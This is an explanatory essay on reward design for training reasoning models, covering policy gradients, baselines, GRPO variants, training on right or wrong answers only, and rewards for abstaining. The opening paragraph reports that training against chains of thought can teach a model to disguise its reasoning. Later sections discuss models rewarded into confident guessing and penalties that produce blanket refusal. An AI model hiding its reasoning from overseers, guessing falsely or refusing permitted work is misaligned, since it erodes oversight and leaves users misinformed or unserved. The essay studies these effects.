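Recent experience gives little reason for confidence that AI companies notice mistakes in their training code. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to the reward function. Anthropic had meant to keep that reasoning out of the reward, since rewarding it can teach a model to disguise its thinking. The error went unnoticed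 for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A complete reversal of the reward would be much easier to see in a model's outputs, so this error is only weak evidence that a company would miss such a reversal. A reversal confined to one term of the reward or one subject would be easier to miss, and the o3-mini experiments suggest that its effects could spread well beyond that subject.

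## Reasoning models: learning from right answers and from wrong ones

A short program can mark a model's answers to many maths and programming problems. It compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 or −1 if they don't. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and a policy-gradient update makes its right attempts more probable and its wrong ones less so. Every token of an attempt gets the same reward, so the update also penalises the sound steps in a failed attempt.

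In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on its wrong answers did about as well as one trained on both right and wrong answers, though it seems natural that a model would learn mostly from its right ones. Later studies have confirmed, qualified or contradicted this finding, and much of the disagreement comes from what a single update does.

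### One reward and one penalty

A language model computes a number $z$, called a logit, for each token it could write next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

To keep the example small, suppose the model chooses between just three complete solutions, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After it samples solution $y$ and receives reward $r$, the policy gradient changes the logits by

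$$\Delta z_v = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(r-b)\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big) & \text{if } v = y,\\ -\alpha\,(r-b)\,\pi(v) & \text{if } v \neq y, \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is the baseline. The table shows one update of each kind after the model samples A, with $\alpha = 1$ and no baseline.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Change in logit, reward 1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
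| Probability after reward 1 | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| Change in logit, reward −1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Probability after reward −1 | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |

The reward moves probability from B and C to A, even if B or C is also right. The penalty lowers A's probability by 16 percentage points, 14 of which go to B, because the logits of the other solutions rise in proportion to their probabilities. This helps if B is right, but if B is also wrong, the penalty has mostly moved probability from one wrong solution to another. Three penalties in a row for A would raise B to 83% and leave C slightly below its initial 10%.

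The same formula applies to each token in a real solution. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.99, its logit changes by only 0.01, so penalising a failed solution does little damage to the model's grammar.

Repeated rewards push $\pi(A)$ towards 1, so the factor $1-\pi(A)$ shrinks and the updates fade. Repeated penalties push $\pi(A)$ towards 0, so the same factor grows towards 1 and A's logit keeps falling by nearly $\alpha$ each time. This is harmless if the model learns only from fresh samples, because it hardly ever samples A.

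### Rewards of 0 and 1, or of −1 and 1

Suppose a model can sample solutions A, B and C, and only A is right. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the model learns only when it samples A. With rewards of −1 and 1, it also learns when it samples B or C. The difference is largest on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it learns from only that one attempt with rewards of 0 and 1, but from all 1,000 with rewards of −1 and 1.

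The average update is nevertheless the same apart from its size. Averaging the formula over the model's own samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \alpha\,\pi(v)\,\big(r(v) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Adding a constant to every reward also adds it to $\bar r$, so it cancels. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average changes are +0.24 for A, −0.18 for B and −0.06 for C. Rewards of −1 and 1 exactly double them, because the gap between right and wrong is twice as large.

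A baseline equal to the average reward makes the individual updates agree as well. The table shows the factor $r-b$ that multiplies each update.

| Sampled solution | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards −1 and 1 | 0 and 1, minus the average of 0.6 | −1 and 1, minus the average of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

In the last two columns, every update differs only by a factor of 2, which a change of learning rate would cancel.

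### Baselines and early commitment

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the baseline does more than reduce the variance of the updates, which is the purpose textbooks usually give for it. Their agent chose between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and at the start it picked the best one less than 1% of the time. They calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then tried baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above it, which give updates with the same variance as each other.

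With the lower baseline, the agent quickly settled on a single action, which in some of the 15 runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run found the best action, although learning could be slower. Some runs got stuck even with the minimum-variance baseline, but none did when the baseline was the agent's own average reward, which is the usual choice in practice.

A low baseline makes $r-b$ positive for almost any action, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries first. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. It also occurred in the choice between routes A and B, where, with no baseline, one early trip along A made the agent more likely to choose A again. With a high baseline, $r-b$ is usually negative, so the agent moves on to other actions.

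In a simpler test with two actions worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues used a baseline of −1, so that even the worthless action had a positive $r-b$. Of 100 runs, 5%, 14% or 22% ended up on the worthless action, with the percentage rising as the step size increased. They proved that an agent can stay stuck like this forever under the natural policy gradient, which makes much larger updates after rare actions. With ordinary policy gradients they saw similar early commitment but did not prove that it can be permanent. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines the idea that preventing commitment may matter more than reducing variance. It measures commitment by how fast an action's probability would approach 1 if the agent sampled that action every time.

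### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

This cancels any shift or positive scaling of the rewards, as standardising returns within a batch does, so rewards of 0 and 1, −1 and 1, or 0 and 100 all give the same advantages. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the wrong ones each get −0.38. If seven are right, they each get +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

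If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets every answer right in 66% of groups, and one that solves it 5% of the time gets every answer wrong just as often. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences. Suppose a grader gives partial credit, and seven answers score 0.500 while the eighth scores 0.501. The advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65, as if the eighth answer were right and the others wrong. If the difference of 0.001 is noise, the update reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce a single right answer among seven wrong ones.

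A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total weight each method gives to a problem's right answers, which equals the weight it gives to the wrong ones. If $p$ is the fraction of right answers, this weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO. Both are largest for problems the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, GRPO's weight is about a fifth of its maximum, and Dr. GRPO's is about a twenty-fifth of its own.

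### Training on right answers only, or on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One version of each model learned only from the right answers, with a reward of 1, and another only from the wrong ones, with a reward of −1. For comparison, they trained the models with PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

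They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, they sampled $n$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ right ones, and averaged

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 depends on how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. One that has a 5% chance on every problem scores 5% at pass@1 and almost 100% at pass@256.

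The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of problems from American mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
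| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only on wrong answers raised pass@1 almost as much as PPO and GRPO did, and it kept or improved pass@256. Training only on right answers also raised pass@1, but it lowered pass@256 on all three tests. The MATH figures are the most reliable because the other two tests are small. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME 2025 has 30, so 53.3% and 56.7% on AIME differ by a single problem.

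The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which scores 94.5% at pass@1 on MATH in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length. Zhu and colleagues trained the model with that mode switched off to see which method would bring the ability back. Training on wrong answers reached 94.0% and GRPO 93.9%, while training on right answers brought no improvement.

These differences are puzzling, because the average update is the same in both kinds of training. One maximises the probability of a right answer and the other minimises the probability of a wrong one, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Both use rewards of 0 and 1, with a baseline of 0 for training on right answers and 1 for training on wrong ones. The differences must therefore come from the details of individual updates, such as the small number of samples, the several updates on each batch of answers, and the optimiser.

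The results of Chung and colleagues suggest how rewarding right answers can make a model favour one solution over another that is equally right. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, each with a probability of 50%. Both are right and earn a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0, sampling the first solution once raises its probability to 73% (at $\alpha = 1$), so the model will probably sample it again and reinforce it further. On average neither solution gains, but chance can make either one dominate. With a baseline of 1, right answers cause no update, so both solutions stay at 50%.

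The training records fit this account. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their randomness, fell quickly when the model was trained on right answers and stayed close to its original level when it was trained on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues explain the result with a similar softmax calculation, except that they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies each change by $\pi(y)$ but leaves its direction the same. They conclude that penalties refine what the model already knows instead of teaching it new behaviour.

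The weighted method, W-REINFORCE, gives right answers a reward of 0.1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. This is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.91 and a slightly higher learning rate. W-REINFORCE had the best or joint best MATH score at every $k$ up to 64. Training only on wrong answers made the model worse after hundreds of updates, and W-REINFORCE avoided this problem.

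### A positive-only method that beat GRPO

Xu and Fang (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. They argue that a hard problem has so many possible wrong answers that penalising a few of them teaches the model little. Their method, POPO, learns only from right answers. Making right answers more likely still makes wrong ones less likely, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *Improve Reasoning Ability by Reinforcing Only from Positive Rollouts*.

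POPO adds three main things to plain training on right answers. It weights each right answer by its share of the total probability of the right answers sampled for that problem. It keeps a second copy of the model, which moves 0.1% of the way toward the first at each step. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with a reward for keeping the model's internal representations similar to those of the copy.

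Xu and Fang trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems and measured pass@8 on five sets of maths problems. POPO's average was higher than GRPO's for all six models, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. They emphasise the AIME 2025 result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where POPO scored 36.67% (11 problems) and GRPO scored 30.00% (9 problems).

The tests of POPO's parts are more informative. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@8 on AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems.

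| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| POPO | 37.3 |
| With equal weights for all right answers | 32.9 |
| Without similarity to the slow copy | 31.7 |
| Without the slow updating of the copy | 30.9 |
| GRPO | 33.3 |
| No training | 27.4 |

Removing any one of these parts leaves POPO no better than GRPO. So the experiments show that a well-stabilised method can work without training on wrong answers, but they don't show that leaving them out helps. Xu and Fang report only pass@8, so their results would not show a loss of diversity at 256 attempts.

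*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simpler way to stabilise positive-only training. Its method, WAPO, keeps only GRPO's positive advantages. In the simplest case, a right answer has a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. Once the model always solves a problem, the weight is zero, so training no longer reinforces whichever solutions happen to be sampled. WAPO did better than earlier positive-only methods that used a constant reward. One of these, RAFT++, often produced just terse answer templates late in training.

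### More weight on right answers or on wrong ones

Most methods learn from both right and wrong answers, so they must set how much weight each kind gets. Decugis and colleagues varied this weighting while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter model for code on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They started from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, then divided the weight of wrong answers by a number $\delta$. Right and wrong answers have equal total weight when $\delta = 1$, and lowering $\delta$ below 1 strengthens the penalties.

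When right answers had more weight, the entropy of the outputs collapsed, as Zhu and colleagues would expect. When wrong answers had more weight, the models learned quickly and kept a high entropy, but rewards and pass@100 eventually fell, and balanced training caught up. High entropy therefore did not guarantee a variety of right answers, and Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100.

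They looked for the cause in the model's weights. With stronger penalties, up to 90% of the change in the 7-billion-parameter model was in its output layer, compared with less than 10% in balanced training. Most of this change was along a single direction. Their explanation is that right programs resemble each other, while wrong ones fail in many unrelated ways. When an update averages over many failures, the differences cancel, leaving only what the failures have in common. In their experiments, this was mainly a tendency to write tokens that aren't code. Suppressing this tendency helps at first, but the model then keeps changing in the same direction and learns little else.

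The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of penalties from that of problem difficulty. On average, a problem with success rate $p$ has an influence proportional to

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this is 1 for every problem. With $\delta = 0.5$, it is 1.9 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 1.1 for one it solves 10% of the time. Stronger penalties therefore also shift training towards easy problems, which could explain some of the lost diversity.

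Their method, FADE, changes the weights during training. It starts by balancing right and wrong answers and giving hard problems extra weight, then strengthens the penalties for wrong answers once entropy falls below a target. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weights, and the larger model reached its best 2,000 steps earlier. Zhu and colleagues suggest the reverse order, with penalties as a warm-up before ordinary training, but neither paper compares the two orders.

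### Why stale answers make penalties dangerous

So far we have assumed that the model learns from its own recent answers. In large training systems, some computers generate answers while others update the model, so an answer may come from a version that is many updates old. The baseline then also changes the average update.

Let $\mu$ be the older model that wrote the answers and $\bar r_\mu$ its average reward. If the training program makes no correction for the answers' age, the average change in a logit is

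$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta z_v] = \alpha\Big[\mu(v)\big(r(v)-b\big) + \big(b-\bar r_\mu\big)\,\pi(v)\Big].$$

The last term determines whether training is stable. If $b$ is below $\bar r_\mu$, the term is negative and pushes an answer's probability down more strongly as that probability rises. If $b$ is above $\bar r_\mu$, the term is positive and makes probable answers even more probable. With fresh data, $\mu = \pi$ and the baseline cancels out.

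Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this process ends if training continues on answers from the same older model. Take $\mu$ to be the original 60%, 30% and 10%, and suppose that A and B are right, with a reward of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of 0. The older model's average reward is 0.9. Their formula gives these final policies:

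| Baseline | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A high baseline therefore preserves alternatives when the data is fresh but removes them when it is stale. Losing B does no harm on this problem, but a language model that loses variety on every problem may do worse on problems it hasn't seen.

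To test this, Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of −1 and 1, and replaced the model that wrote the answers only every 250 updates. In all seven runs that used the group's average reward as the baseline, training collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made it stable. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, this changes the factors from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. Raising the baseline above the average made the collapse come sooner. (Decugis and colleagues list this method among those that favour penalties, but the shift that Arnal and colleagues recommend favours rewards.)

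The small shift also adds 0.1 to the reward for every answer the older model wrote, right or wrong. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) therefore interprets it as added imitation of the older model, which keeps the new model from moving too far from it. This works like the KL penalty in the GPT-2 experiments, but with the two models swapped in the divergence.

An outside test found a smaller benefit. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the method with GRPO on stale data and seven sets of maths problems. The method averaged 48.4%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, and scored higher on four sets and lower on three. The paper's own method, which corrects differently for the age of the data, reached 59.4%.

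Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, found the same kind of collapse when separate machines generated answers and trained on them at the same time. Without a correction for stale answers, training collapsed on all three models they tried, even though the advantages in each group summed to zero. They attribute this to old wrong answers to which the current model already assigns very low probability. The loss multiplies each advantage by the average of $-\log\pi$ over the answer's tokens. The value of $-\log\pi$ is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001, so a few stale wrong answers can dominate the loss.

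However, the gradient of the loss changes the model, not the loss's value. For each token, the gradient contains the factor $1-\pi$, which approaches but never exceeds 1 as the token's probability falls. The danger is that the penalty doesn't fade when it is no longer needed.

Both of their remedies weaken such penalties. One multiplies all penalties by 0.2. The other, ASymPO, divides each answer's update by its average $-\log\pi$, so the penalty in the example above would be a tenth as strong for the less likely token. Both prevented the collapse on all three models. ASymPO's average accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's on one model and slightly lower on two. Its advantage is that the training system doesn't have to store the older model's probabilities.

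GRPO and PPO use those stored probabilities to limit their updates. They multiply each update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stop penalising a token once this ratio falls below a threshold, typically 0.8. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also uses such ratios, but treats right and wrong answers differently.

### Which disagreements have an explanation

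The age of the data explains the clearest conflict, which is that penalties can preserve variety in one experiment and destroy it in the other. Zhu and colleagues trained on fresh answers, where a baseline cannot change the average update, and they used the limit of 0.8 to stop repeated penalties. Arnal and colleagues used answers up to 250 updates old and no such limit.

The length of training probably explains part of the conflict with Decugis and colleagues, because a short run could show the early benefits of training on wrong answers but end before the later harm appears. Zhu and colleagues saw such training deteriorate after hundreds of updates. In the programming experiments, which ran for tens of thousands of steps, successive updates with strong penalties all pointed in nearly the same direction from about step 600.

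*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checking programs that can prove an answer wrong but not right. A failed test shows that code has a bug, but code can pass every available test and still be wrong. Of Qwen3-4B's answers that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, and 65% were wrong on another set. Rewarding every pass therefore reinforces some wrong answers.

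Their method, NOPO, uses only penalties and limits them in two ways. The penalty for a wrong answer fades once the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. The penalty is also proportional to the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group in which every answer failed has no effect. Penalties in such a group would move probability to other answers without evidence that any of them is better. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, in per cent.

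| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| W-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

At 512 attempts, these results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues and are stronger. GRPO scored below the untrained model, while the two methods that rely mainly on penalties scored far above it. The results disagree at a single attempt, where training on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on MATH, but here NOPO was 10 points behind GRPO and W-REINFORCE scored below the untrained model. Unreliable passes can't explain this, since they should have hurt GRPO most.

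It is also unclear why strong penalties improved results over many attempts for Xu and colleagues but reduced pass@100 for Decugis and colleagues, even though both groups trained models to write code. NOPO's two brakes may explain the difference, but W-REINFORCE has neither and still did well.

POPO's success is also hard to explain. Xu and Fang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as Zhu and colleagues did, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. The number of attempts can't explain it either. At pass@8 on AIME 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that training on right answers only scored 18.6%, against 24.0% for GRPO, whereas Xu and Fang found that POPO beat GRPO. Two likely reasons are POPO's stabilising parts and its larger set of problems, which gives the model less chance to repeat the same solutions. Testing POPO on the 7,500 MATH problems, with up to 256 attempts, would help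 show how much each contributes.

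## Language models that guess or abstain: the size of the penalty for a wrong answer

In those experiments, the models had to answer every problem. Suppose instead that a model can also reply "I don't know". It receives 1 for a right answer, $-c$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c,$$

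so answering is better than abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

C. K. Chow derived this kind of threshold in 1970 for automatic recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. The table shows the threshold for four penalties.

| Penalty $c$ | Answer if $p$ is above | Expected reward for answering at $p = 60\%$ | At $p = 80\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
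| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Adding 1 to all three rewards changes nothing. With $c = 3$ they become 2, −2 and 1. At $p = 80\%$, answering now has an expected reward of 1.2 and abstaining gives 1, so answering is still ahead by 0.2. With $c = 1$ the rewards become 2, 0 and 1, and the threshold stays at 50% although no reward is negative any more. Each question brings exactly one reward, so every policy gains the same amount from the shift. Only the intervals matter:

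$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{reward for abstaining} - \text{reward for a wrong answer}}{\text{reward for a right answer} - \text{reward for a wrong answer}}.$$

A penalty of 3 is equivalent to scoring a right answer 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so $c = 0$ and the threshold is zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, while abstaining scores 0.

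Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing plausible falsehoods because benchmarks favour guessing over abstaining. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text but can't work out arbitrary facts that it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

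"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold $t$, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for mistakes and a score of 0 for "I don't know". (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) A single model can then be best under every penalty. Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains more often does better under some penalties, and one that guesses more often does better under others.

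A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but GPT-5-mini would score higher with any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer. When the models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

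Four larger models answered the same questions in February 2026. The table gives their average scores with a penalty of 1. For the last column, each model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
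| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, so they could adjust to it somewhat without special training. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model still scored below zero without the consistency check, and would have done better to abstain on every question.

### Three rewards instead of two

A benchmark influences a model only through its developers' choices, but the same grading can also be used directly as the reward in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes for GRPO training on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first gave −1 for "I don't know" and the second gave 0. The paper also tested rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining.

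The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B when given retrieved documents. The last two columns give the share of right answers minus one or three times the share of wrong answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, $c=1$ | Score, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 | −58.2 |
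| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as the formula predicts. It almost disappears at a threshold of zero, which supports Kalai and colleagues' account. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a neutral reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with two rewards was wrong on nearly all of them.

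Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best, but they measure truthfulness by the score at $c = 1$, which the neutral reward trains the model to maximise. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher.

The gain also depended on whether Llama had documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, its share of right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% with documents but fell slightly without them, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Wrong answers fell sharply in both cases.

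Other methods vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on any question that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, but this lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest the list of such questions went out of date as the model learned. *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward to 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, and lowers it when the model refuses too many questions in a batch.

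### Making honest confidence the best policy

If a model gives its confidence as a number, the user can choose the threshold. Training has to make that number match the true chance that the answer is right. If the penalty is the distance $|q - y|$ between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model can lower its average penalty by overstating its confidence. For example, if the true chance is 70%, stating 70% incurs an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, while stating 100% incurs only 0.30.

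Squaring the distance corrects this. The average of $(q-y)^2$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. In the example, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome is called the Brier score. A rule that gives the honest probability the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule.

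The Brier score alone is a bad reward. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $p$ as its confidence, its average penalty is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the model can get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 31% to 0.6% when the Brier score was the only reward.

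Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being right:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

For an honest model the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores also work if they are bounded and correctness has enough weight. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded. Under it, an honest model with an even chance of being right would expect a reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, but could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Models may not learn to do this in every run, since one logarithmic reward that included correctness reached 72% accuracy in the 2026 comparison, against 63% for a Brier version.

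Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model. When that model was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its gap fell only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other sets of questions, the gap was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model.

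### One model for every threshold

Training a model to follow a threshold in the question proved harder. An earlier attempt drew thresholds at random, put them in the prompt and set the penalties to match, but the model's behaviour hardly depended on the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know", the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

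He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so they multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, this gradually changes the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor does not change the threshold, but it affected what the model learned. The model failed to distinguish between thresholds when $b$ was fixed at 1 from the start, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when $b$ was fixed at 0.

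A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical, and tested on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still below the 90% accuracy that the highest threshold called for.

The two approaches are closely related. With $b = 1$, the reward at threshold $t$ is $y - t$ for an answer and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model states a confidence of $q$, and a separate rule keeps its answer whenever $t$ is at most $q$. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

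$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = 2qy - q^2 = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where the last step uses $y^2 = y$. This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, which therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once.

Neither approach was clearly better in He and colleagues' tests. Averaged over thresholds and questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher when it stated a confidence (0.235 against 0.214), while a 30-billion-parameter model scored higher when it followed the threshold directly (0.261 against 0.236). They trained each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

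### When penalties produce blanket refusal

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Answering everything has an expected reward of −0.8 per question, refusing everything gives 0, and answering only the easy half gives 0.3. Answering only the easy half is best, but learning may stop at refusing everything, much as the unskilled wolf learned to crash because crashing brought a smaller loss.

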